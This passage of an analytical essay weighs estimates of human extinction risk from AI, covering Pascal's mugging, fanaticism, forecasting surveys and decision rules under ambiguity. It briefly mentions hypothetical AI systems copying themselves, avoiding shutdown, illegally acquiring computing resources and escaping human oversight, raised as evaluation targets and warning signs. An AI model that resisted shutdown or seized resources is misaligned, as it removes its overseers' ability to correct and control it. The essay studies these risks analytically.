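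Charlie's 1% isn't a tiny probability either. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people treated 1% risks as if they were zero. In one, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and in another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He argues from these results that our intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. That seems fair for the insurance, but most of the horror at the airstrike comes from the fact that Charlie would be killing software engineers and risking a war. If he only had to delay the cluster for a month while inspectors looked at it, acting on a 1% credence wouldn't seem crazy.

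### Whether the probabilities for AI are tiny

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that people who dismiss the risk from AI have forgotten an elementary rule of safety. The rule, as Price (2023) states it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He is criticizing an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

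Price bases his standard for acceptable risk on commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. The estimator's 0.67% is about 67,000 times that bound. Even the known-threats figure, which she would use if she were sure that AI is nothing like a new species, is about 540 times the bound. The comparison is loose, because a flight lasts hours and her figures cover fifty years, but by Price's standard she has to take the risk seriously whichever class is right.

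Price considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything if someone claimed it could cause a big enough disaster. He calls this a reasonable point and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he doesn't think the objection applies to AI, "where claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny". Based on his reference classes, Freitas-Groff also denies that concern about AI is a Pascal's mugging.

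A high claimed probability can't be enough by itself, because the mugger also claims that he will certainly pay. Pascal's own credence is what counts, and he has no reason to raise it. Price's answer therefore depends on the part about expertise. He names Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, among the leading scientists who are worried, and concedes that there are major figures on the other side. Their disagreement may be a good reason to keep the weight on the pessimistic component well away from zero. (How far anyone should trust a particular weight is a harder question.)

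The probabilities can become tiny again when someone asks what she can do personally. A 0.67% chance of extinction doesn't mean that her donation has a 0.67% chance of preventing it. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to talk a descendant of Pascal into buying him a pint, using only plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. His argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't involve magic.

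However, the EA Forum's article compares work on such causes with voting. One vote has a very small chance of deciding an election, yet few people regard voting as a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison works best when many people contribute to something that has a reasonable chance of succeeding as a whole, and the drinker in the pub can't point to anything like that. Suppose a safety programme would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000 and needs 10,000 equal contributors. On average, each contributor lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million. If all of them dismiss their own share as negligible, the programme won't happen.

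### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley avoid the philosophical problem by asking what governments would do if they applied their usual methods. American agencies assign a dollar value to small reductions in the risk of death when they regulate roads and pollution. The Department of Transportation's lowest value is $7 million for each life a policy saves in expectation.

They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least five billion people. Adapting estimates by Ord, they put the combined risk at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a list of measures, including better detection of new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, which they expect to cost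 less than $400 billion and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

That reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, and discount at 7% a year, the highest rate regulators use. The benefits are still worth $646 billion, of which about 80% goes to Americans alive now. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would raise the benefits to more than five times the costs.

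The weakest number is the estimated reduction in risk, which nobody can measure. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match our present evidence, and claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They allow at most about $10 billion for AI, and most of the money goes to other problems.

At the same price per life and with the same discounting, spending $10 billion on AI risk pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 117,000. If a fifth of the estimator's fifty-year risk falls in the coming decade, the spending has to remove only about 0.6% of that decade's risk. If she were certain of the known-threats class, it would have to remove 79% of a much smaller risk. The spending is therefore easy to justify with a 10% weight on the species class and doubtful with no weight on it. The result still depends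 on the pessimistic component, but it doesn't require accepting fanaticism or counting any future people.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that the argument from future generations "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for future people never to exist, then governments should impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care, heavily restrict new technology, and build underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would reject such policies, and Shulman and Thornley think that even people who care greatly about the distant future should ask governments for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they argue would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

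### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to escape the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019 as Nicolausian discounting. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, Monton's rule is to do this before maximising expected utility.

Monton's argument for ignoring very small probabilities, as Wilkinson reports it, starts from the fact that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of similar gambles because the wins eventually make up for the losses, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds of one in 10 quadrillion. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when only one person's life is at stake. In moral decisions, however, how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and if they all take such gambles, some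 may pay off. Extinction doesn't fit either case very well, because no later gambles could make up for the loss.

Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities has to be quite low. Suppose we ignore anything below 0.1%. About 41,000 of 330 million Americans die on the roads each year, so an average American's annual chance of dying that way is about 1 in 8,000. By this rule, seat belts would be pointless. Yet regulators routinely ask people what they would pay to avoid risks of 1 in 10,000, and people do pay. A threshold low enough to include the risk of dying on the roads would also include the estimator's 0.67%.

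A deeper problem is deciding which probabilities to compare with the threshold. Suppose someone gives 1% to a model in which AI certainly causes extinction, and uses the 0.1% threshold, so she keeps the model. After more thought, she divides it into 20 variants, which differ in which company builds the AI and how it gains control. Each has a weight of 0.05%, so she now ignores all of them. If she applies the rule to the final outcome instead, the same beliefs give extinction a probability of at least 1%, and she has to take it seriously.

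A threshold of 1% keeps the estimator's species class, at 10%, but removes extinction, at 0.67%. A threshold of 0.1% keeps extinction if she treats it as a single outcome, but removes it if she considers each of the fifty years separately, since the average is about 0.013% per year. A threshold of 2% would remove all hundred of the cosmologist's ranges, including the ones in which we are safe.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this dependence on how a person divides up the possibilities "partition sensitivity". *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes fixing it by grouping similar outcomes before comparing them with the threshold. This is fairly natural for extinction, because it makes little difference to the victims which variant killed them. The estimator would add up every route to extinction and get her mixture mean. A component with a small weight could still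 dominate that mean, as long as the total was above the threshold.

The repair is less convincing when losses vary in size, because one must then decide whether a disaster that kills seven billion people belongs in the same group as one that kills eight billion. A more systematic version, called tail discounting, removes the extreme ends of a distribution when their total probability is small enough. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise procedures of this kind, including tail discounting, either lead to verdicts much like the fanatic's or produce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Cibinel thinks letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

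Another argument for allowing some such threshold is that people can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so they must be allowed to treat a probability very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the threshold. If people may ignore anything below some tiny probability, they must also be allowed to ignore probabilities slightly above it, and by repeating this step they could end up ignoring everything.

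### Sizes at which the objection applies

A tiny weight can't dominate a large total if the loss is the same in every component. When the pessimistic component supplies more than half of the expected harm, the mixture mean m is less than twice that component's term:

m < 2w·p_H.

Since p_H can't be more than 1, m is also less than 2w. With a weight of one in a million, for example, the species class dominates only if the benign probability is below about one in 15 million. With eight billion people alive, the total expected harm would then be at most about 1,100 deaths, which may be worth some effort but couldn't justify an airstrike.

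Counting only people who are alive also protects the estimator from muggers. Suppose a stranger threatens to wipe out humanity, and she gives his threat the same probability that Pascal gave his mugger's promise, one in 10 quadrillion. The expected loss is less than a millionth of a life. At $7 million per life, she should pay him no more than about $6.

This protection disappears if there are enough future people. The table shows how much the species class contributes at different weights, first counting only the eight billion people alive today and then adding a million future people for each of them.

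| Weight on the species class | Probability of extinction it contributes | Expected deaths, living people only | Expected lives lost, counting future people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 149 | 54 million | 54 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 14,900 | 535,000 | 535 billion |
| One in a million | 1 in 15 million | 535 | 535 million |
| One in a trillion | 1 in 15 trillion | 0.0005 | 535 |

In the bottom row, someone who counts future people fully would let 500 living people die to remove a risk she puts at 1 in 15 trillion. The objection from fanaticism is about choices like this. *In Defence of Moderation*, by Jacob Barrett, gives a more extreme case: a charity with a 1 in 10^18 chance of creating 10^27 happy lives. Its expected value is a billion lives, so a donor who maximises expected value has to choose it over saving a thousand lives for certain.

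The number of future people is uncertain, and a model that predicts an enormous number can dominate the expected stake even at a small weight. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, quotes one writer who allows a one in a trillion chance that the future contains something like 2^1,000,000,000,000,000 happy minds. No plausible increase in confidence that AI is harmless would offset that number. The writer could also increase it by adding a zero to the exponent, much as the mugger could have promised more days.

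In the top two rows, the estimator's concern doesn't depend on future people. At a 10% weight, the expected loss among the living is 54 million deaths, and even at 0.1% it is more than ten times the number of people killed on American roads each year. She can act on these figures without being a fanatic, though what she may do to other people to reduce the expected deaths is a separate question. Charlie's 1% is also well within this range, and the cosmologist's 1% would be too if he had any reason for it.

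## How far the weight can be trusted

The estimator avoids the charge of fanaticism because her weight on the species class is 10% rather than one in a trillion. But the 10% is a judgment, and her mean is almost exactly proportional to it. The mean is 0.67% at a weight of 10%, and it would be 0.07% at 1% and 2.0% at 30%.

A mixture's mean isn't always this sensitive to the weight. If inventions were the benign class, increasing the weight from 10% to 20% would raise her mean only from 4.2% to 4.5%.

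She might say that she isn't sure about the weight either, and that 1% and 10% seem equally reasonable. Averaging them gives a weight of 5.5%, which has no more evidence behind it than the weight she doubted. The mean is then 0.37%, and 90% of it comes from the possibility that the weight should be 10%.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A good theory could make up for the lack of a reference class of past cases. Astronomers, for example, have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to larger ones that nobody has observed. But nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance, so the estimates rest on the judgment of forecasters, who disagree enormously.

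Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the weight on the species class that would give the estimator roughly the same mean.

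| Forecaster | Estimate | Equivalent weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 5.6% |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 15% |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 45% |
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | none is high enough |

Her 10% is well inside this range, but so are weights that would make her mean several times higher or lower.

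Track records can hardly tell us whose estimates of very small probabilities to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, and the other never goes below 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would score better.

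Those numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A test using only rare events could be much shorter. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. So if none did, that would be evidence that 1% was too high. But nobody can collect 300 events that resemble extinction from AI, and skill at forecasting elections might not carry over to such events, so the missing reference class is still a problem.

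They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high number can signal commitment to the safety community. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. If such biases have tripled the weight on the pessimistic component, they have roughly tripled the estimator's mean.

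Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also ask whether their policies would help if the risk is high.

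This reply seems right, because the unreliability of an estimate isn't evidence that the weight is low. Governments also have to choose whether or not they have a reliable estimate. Suppose a measure is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 0.1%. With the estimator's two classes, a government that rejects the measure on cost grounds is acting as if the weight on the species class were below 1.4%, even if its officials refuse to name a number.

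Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that doesn't depend on the risk being low. They say a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants a restriction has the burden of proof. This is a serious objection to banning open AI models because of a made-up number, but a much weaker one to funding safety research.

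### What safe years can show

By Bayes' theorem, evidence E changes the odds on the pessimistic component to

w′/(1 − w′) = w/(1 − w) × P(E | pessimistic) / P(E | benign),

where w′ is the new weight. The evidence therefore moves the weight only if one component made it more likely than the other did.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% a year under the pessimistic component and 0.1% under the benign one. The chance of ten safe years in a row is then 11% under the pessimistic component and 99% under the benign one, so observing them would reduce a 10% weight on the pessimistic component to about 1.2%. The average risk for the next year would fall from 2.1% to 0.34%. The pessimistic component would still account for 71% of that risk, and its share would fall below half only after 14 safe years in total.

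The estimator's own classes are much harder to tell apart in this way. Under the species class, extinction has a 6.69% chance over fifty years, so humanity would survive them 93% of the time. If humanity lived alongside superhuman AI for fifty years without dying out, her weight on that class would drop only from 10% to 9.4%, because survival is strong evidence only against a model in which extinction was likely.

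And superhuman AI doesn't exist yet. If both components predict safety until it does, the chance of safe years so far is 100% under each, and those years change nothing. MIRI's argument is about systems that outperform humans, so a decade in which weaker systems fail to kill everyone is what MIRI would have predicted anyway. (Safe years can still count against someone who predicted an earlier catastrophe.)

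### Are these probabilities canonical?

The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* generalizes this point about safe years. It calls a probability *canonical* if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on roughly the same value from the available evidence. The risk of an asteroid impact is canonical, because routine observations of orbits bring everyone's estimates closer together. According to the essay, the risk from AI is not, because the history of AI so far fits a model that predicts doom just as well as it fits one that predicts safety.

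The two frameworks in its main example come from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without it. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which people welcome an incoming asteroid because it might make them immortal. The essayist treats both frameworks as hypothetical and doesn't claim to speak for either man.

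In the essay, a framework works like a programming language. A theory that takes a short program to state in one language may take a long one in another, so doom can be a simple prediction in one framework and a complicated one in another. Each extra bit of length halves the theory's prior weight.

One might hope that averaging over many models would smooth this out. The essayist denies it, and a calculation with the estimator's classes supports the denial. If two people agree on p_H and p_L but give the pessimistic component different weights, w_A and w_B, their means differ by

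(w_A − w_B)(p_H − p_L).

Suppose the species view takes ten bits fewer to state than the benign view in one framework, and ten bits more in another. The odds on the species view are then 1,024 to 1 in the first framework and 1 to 1,024 in the second. Averaging over the two views gives means of 6.7% and 0.012%, which are almost as far apart as the two classes themselves. Averaging can't settle a dispute about the weights, because it takes them as inputs.

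The size of the gap in practice is uncertain. The essay assumes, with a "perhaps", that changing frameworks flips the weights of whole groups of models, but nobody has written either view as a program and counted the bits. Averaging does narrow the gap when the rival frameworks share some common ground. If both people gave half their weight to a moderate model with a 1% risk, their means would be 3.8% and 0.51%, which differ by a factor of less than 8 instead of about 560.

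#### Evidence that pushes two frameworks apart

According to the essay, new evidence can also make the disagreement worse. Suppose a company's new model finds many zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the developers don't know about. In the asteroid framework, this means AI abilities are growing faster than human control, so the risk goes up. In the surgery framework, the discovery might be a warning that prompts governments to regulate in time, so the risk goes down.

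The essayist models the disagreement between the frameworks as a random walk, in which each piece of evidence narrows or widens the gap by one step. The gap may never close if more than half of the evidence widens it. Otherwise it eventually closes, but this can take a long time. Closing a ten-step gap takes 50 pieces of evidence on average if 40% of the evidence widens it and 500 if 49% does, but nobody has measured the real percentage.

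Perfectly rational people can diverge in this way, but only within limits. Someone who thinks the exploits lower the risk has to think that finding none would have raised it, because the possible findings can't all lower the estimate. The same event can also lead the two frameworks to different predictions, which help to choose between them. Suppose new regulation within two years has an 80% chance under the surgery framework and a 30% chance under the asteroid framework. If no regulation appears, the odds on the asteroid framework rise by a factor of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, which would raise a 10% weight to 28%.

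The essayist's statement that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change the priors is true only of models whose predictions are identical until the catastrophe. One can always invent two such models, but people who actually disagree about AI also tend to disagree about how training works or how governments react, and evidence on some of those questions will appear before any catastrophe.

If the exploits double the species figure, halve the figure for known threats, and are equally likely under both classes, the estimator's mean should rise from 0.67% to 1.34%. The reassuring interpretation barely changes her mean because the benign class contributes so little to it.

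The essay also criticizes defining catastrophe as the "permanent loss of humanity's potential". A loss is permanent only if humanity never recovers, and no finite stretch of history can establish that. Any workable test will misclassify some futures, and people with different frameworks may choose different tests. This problem affects surveys about permanent disempowerment, but the estimator mostly avoids it because she counts only extinction, which happens at a definite time.

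As a remedy, the essayist suggests that the rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before doom, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. They would also have to agree on whether seeing it, or not seeing it, should raise or lower their estimates.

### An attempt to find such events

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried something similar in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100.

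The participants changed their estimates very little. The median worried participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. But the researchers had recruited people who strongly disagreed, and such people may be harder to persuade than most.

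One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress went by without one. On average, the two groups expected the answer to close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between them, or roughly 5%.

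The 5% is an average over possible answers. A question with a 10% chance of halving the gap and a 90% chance of leaving it unchanged would also close 5% of it on average, so a question can be worth asking even if it will probably settle nothing.

A bigger obstacle was that the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds were about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. In many cases, answering one group's question wouldn't have persuaded the other.

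Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, such as large mammals. In effect, the two groups disagreed about how much weight to give the species class.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. For a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Both expected AI to outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. For someone unsure which group is right, the 2100 figures still produce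 tail dominance, because a 0.6% weight on the worried group's 20% is enough to supply half of the mean.

### Estimates from 2026

More recent forecasts put the risk well above the sceptics' 0.12%, though they often cover outcomes broader than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026 and defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

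| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's estimates of catastrophes caused by AI. Someone who is unsure how fast AI will progress can average the two rows, weighting each by how likely she thinks that scenario is. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her mean for 2100 is 3.6%, and the rapid scenario supplies 56% of it. The rapid scenario would supply half at a weight of about 17%. That is much more than the species class needs against known threats, because the slow scenario is already fairly dangerous. The weight on rapid progress is also easier to correct, since everyone will be able to see by 2030 how fast AI has progressed.

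AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed a much larger sample in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the AI researchers who answered gave a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median had been 5% about a year earlier, in 2023. No catastrophe happened in between, so either the researchers learned something from progress in AI or the mood and make-up of the sample changed.

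Only about a tenth of those invited responded. Out of 19,874 invitations, 1,489 people answered the question across its three versions, and their answers averaged 18.2%. If everyone else would have said zero, the mean would fall to 1.4% and the median to zero. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result could depend on who chose to answer.

The wording may matter too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four differently worded questions about existential risk got similar answers that year. This is decent evidence that the exact phrasing made little difference, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, because all four questions asked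 about something like extinction.

Some researchers at AI companies give still higher numbers or shorter timescales. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, says about half. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and admit the sample isn't representative.

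No weighting of the estimator's two classes can produce a mean of 10%, because even full weight on the species class would give her only 6.69%. Part of the difference arises because the surveys cover broader outcomes. But Hubinger's estimate is for extinction alone, so it, like MIRI's, must rest on something other than these base rates.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

One can also estimate the risk without choosing a reference class. Cappelen and colleagues do this with four survival stories. AI might never become powerful enough to threaten humanity, governments might ban it, its goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom, which here includes near-extinction and loss of autonomy within a few thousand years, requires all four to fail.

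If each of four safeguards has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A strong optimist who gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working gets a 0.01% chance of doom, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. A ninefold difference in the chance that each safeguard fails becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of doom.

Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist is unreasonably confident and that the risk is at least 5%. To get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives an 80% chance to AI never becoming extremely powerful, for technical or political reasons, still needs 75% confidence in the remaining safeguards. This calculation is a useful check on casual optimism, but whether 75% is too confident depends on arguments about alignment and oversight that it doesn't address.

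Someone torn between optimism and pessimism also cannot use 50% at every step. If she gives half her weight to each set of numbers, her probability of doom is the average of 66% and 0.01%, or about 33%, rather than 6.25%. If one safeguard failed, that would be evidence that the pessimist was right, and her confidence in the next would drop from 50% to 18%. This is another case of tail dominance, since the pessimist's numbers would supply more than half of her total even if she gave them a weight of only 0.02%.

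Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, found another way in which the safeguards depend on one another. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from such methods, a failure of alignment cuts that chance to 25%, and the probability of doom rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If bans count as a further form of oversight and get an equal share, the probability of doom is 10.4%.

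The original formula already uses the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed, as Grossi acknowledges, so his point is about the numbers people put into it. His own numbers depend on how he divides oversight into methods. If there were one method that needs aligned AI and three that don't, all equally likely, the probability of doom would be 7.8%.

Grossi also warns about survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown story with a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%, and adding four such stories instead lowers it to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving a number or even a range. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung gives an example of what the list may be missing: worlds with many superhuman AI systems, some of which don't fit any of the four stories.

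In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a possible fifth story and agree that their estimate is an upper bound, but they doubt it is far too high. They say that when a friend misses a party, the reason is usually one the host could have listed beforehand. The analogy is a little generous to their view, because hosts have seen many friends miss parties, while nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI.

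Estimates like these can also change the risk they describe. Grossi suggests that after disasters such as Chernobyl, fear of nuclear power greatly reduced research funding and left the world with older, less safe reactors. A failed attempt to ban powerful AI might likewise slow safety research, leaving people with only outdated methods of control when someone built it anyway.

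## Which quantity should guide a decision

Nobody can tell the estimator whether her weight on the species class should be 1% or 30%, but she still has to decide what to do. She could go by the weight and reason that the alarming class is probably the wrong one. She could go by the mean, regardless of which component contributes most of it. Or she could go by the spread between her components and give extra attention to how bad the outcome would be if the alarming one is right.

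Two simpler cases show how these answers differ. In the first, everyone knows that the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. In the second, the chance is 50% under a component with a 10% weight and zero under a component with a 90% weight. The mean is 5% in both cases. If the catastrophe would cost L, how much should someone pay for complete protection?

### Going by the weight

The simplest rule is to act on the likeliest model:

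choose the action with the highest expected utility in the component with the largest weight.

Someone who follows this rule gives up as much as 5% of L in the first case and nothing in the second. That is hard to defend, since a person who is 90% sure that a mushroom is edible shouldn't eat it. The rule also depends on how people divide the models. If the estimator splits her benign class into ten versions that count slightly different threats, each version gets 9%, and the species class becomes the most likely even though her beliefs haven't changed.

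GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes a more careful rule. A sequence thinker puts everything into one calculation, which a single huge number can dominate. A cluster thinker weighs the conclusions of several perspectives and limits the influence of uncertain ones, however high the stakes they imply. For a cluster thinker, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty counts no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

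Karnofsky finds this way of thinking hard to formalise. A crude version would cap the gain that any one model can contribute:

score(a) = Σ wᵢ · min(gᵢ(a), K).

Here gᵢ(a) is the net gain from action a if model i is right, K is the cap, and a is worth doing if the score is positive. If K is 10% of L, someone using this rule would pay at most about 1.1% of L in the second case. (Karnofsky's own weights measure robustness, roughly the chance that his view would stay the same if he learned more, so they aren't quite credences.)

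He has several reasons for limiting the influence of uncertain models. A long calculation can be badly wrong because of one missing step. If one model in a combined forecast differs from the others by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation is a coding error. A drunk person who thinks of an ingenious argument for jumping off something high should ignore it rather than try to discount it by the right amount, because being drunk would also impair their choice of discount. He also thinks that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends has to be. This applies much more to Charlie's airstrike on Silicon Valley than to a grant for safety research.

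The rule's drawback is that it can ignore enormous differences in scale. Karnofsky accepts that a sign that one charity is better run may count as much as a claim that another charity's goal matters 200 billion times more. For the estimator, a precaution that halves the species risk saves about 27 million lives in expectation. If no model may count for more than a million lives, she should reject the precaution once it sacrifices the equivalent of 111,000 lives. With a cap of 100 million, she should accept a sacrifice of up to 11 million, but her evidence does not determine where to set the cap.

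Karnofsky also admits that he has dismissed good arguments this way. He at first resisted some views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, but later found that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought.

### Going by the mean or the spread

Expected utility theory recommends the action with the lowest expected loss:

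expected loss of a = cost(a) + L · Σ wᵢpᵢ(a),

where pᵢ(a) is the probability of catastrophe in component i if someone takes action a. The weights and probabilities matter only through their sum. For someone who makes one choice and can't learn anything first, two priors that give the same sum for every available action are therefore equivalent. Such a person pays up to 5% of L in both of the simple cases.

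The main complaint about this rule is that it treats a guess like a measurement. Many people would rather face a known risk. Daniel Ellsberg described two urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify both preferences, because if it is below one half, the probability of drawing black is above one half.

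Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a strict rule for it:

choose a to maximise the minimum of E_π[u(a)] over all π in Π,

where Π is a set of probability models that the person takes seriously and E_π[u(a)] is the expected utility of a under model π. This max-min rule assumes the worst model in the set, so in the second case its follower would pay up to 50% of L. The weights have disappeared, and a component with a weight of one in a million would count as much as one with 99%. Everything depends on which models get into the set.

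The max-min rule can also make people avoid free information. Suppose a £100 bet pays out if a fair coin lands heads and a ball from Ellsberg's second urn is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. The chance of winning is one half whatever the mix of red and black balls, so a max-min bettor values the bet at £50. After she sees the coin, the bet depends on one colour, and the worst possible urn has no balls of that colour, so she would sell the bet for a penny. Because this happens whichever way the coin lands, she would pay not to see the result early.

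Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a milder rule that keeps the weights:

choose a to maximise Σ wᵢ · φ(EUᵢ(a)),

where EUᵢ(a) is the expected utility of a in component i. The function φ is concave, which means that it penalises bad components more than it rewards good ones. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility. Its cost is that somebody has to choose how far φ bends, and no evidence about AI bears on that.

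The table shows the most that someone following each rule would pay for complete protection, as a percentage of L. Survival has a utility of 1 and the catastrophe has a utility of 0.

| Rule | Known 5% risk | 10% weight on a 50% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest model | 5% | 0% |
| Capped models (K = 10% of L) | 5% | 1.1% |
| Mean | 5% | 5% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion (φ = logarithm) | 5% | 6.7% |
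| Max-min | 5% | 50% |

The five rules give the same answer for the known risk and completely different answers for the mixture. Expected utility is the most defensible of them here, because its answer doesn't depend on an arbitrary cap, curve or way of dividing up the models. But the mean that people usually quote is the probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything, and that alone isn't enough to decide what to do.

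### What an action changes

Let rᵢ(a) be the amount by which action a lowers the probability of catastrophe in component i. An expected-utility maximiser should value the action at

L · Σ wᵢ·rᵢ(a) − cost(a).

The mean risk can differ from the amount of risk an action would remove. In titotal's post, Harriet is torn between three models, and her mean risk of doom is 5.7%. Most of that comes from the first model, which has a 5% weight and in which doom is almost certain. If nothing could prevent doom in that model, it accounts for most of the mean but none of the value of acting. In her second model, which has a 70% weight, the risk is 1%. A measure that halves that risk lowers her overall risk by 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35 percentage points, which is a reason to take it even though her mean barely changes.

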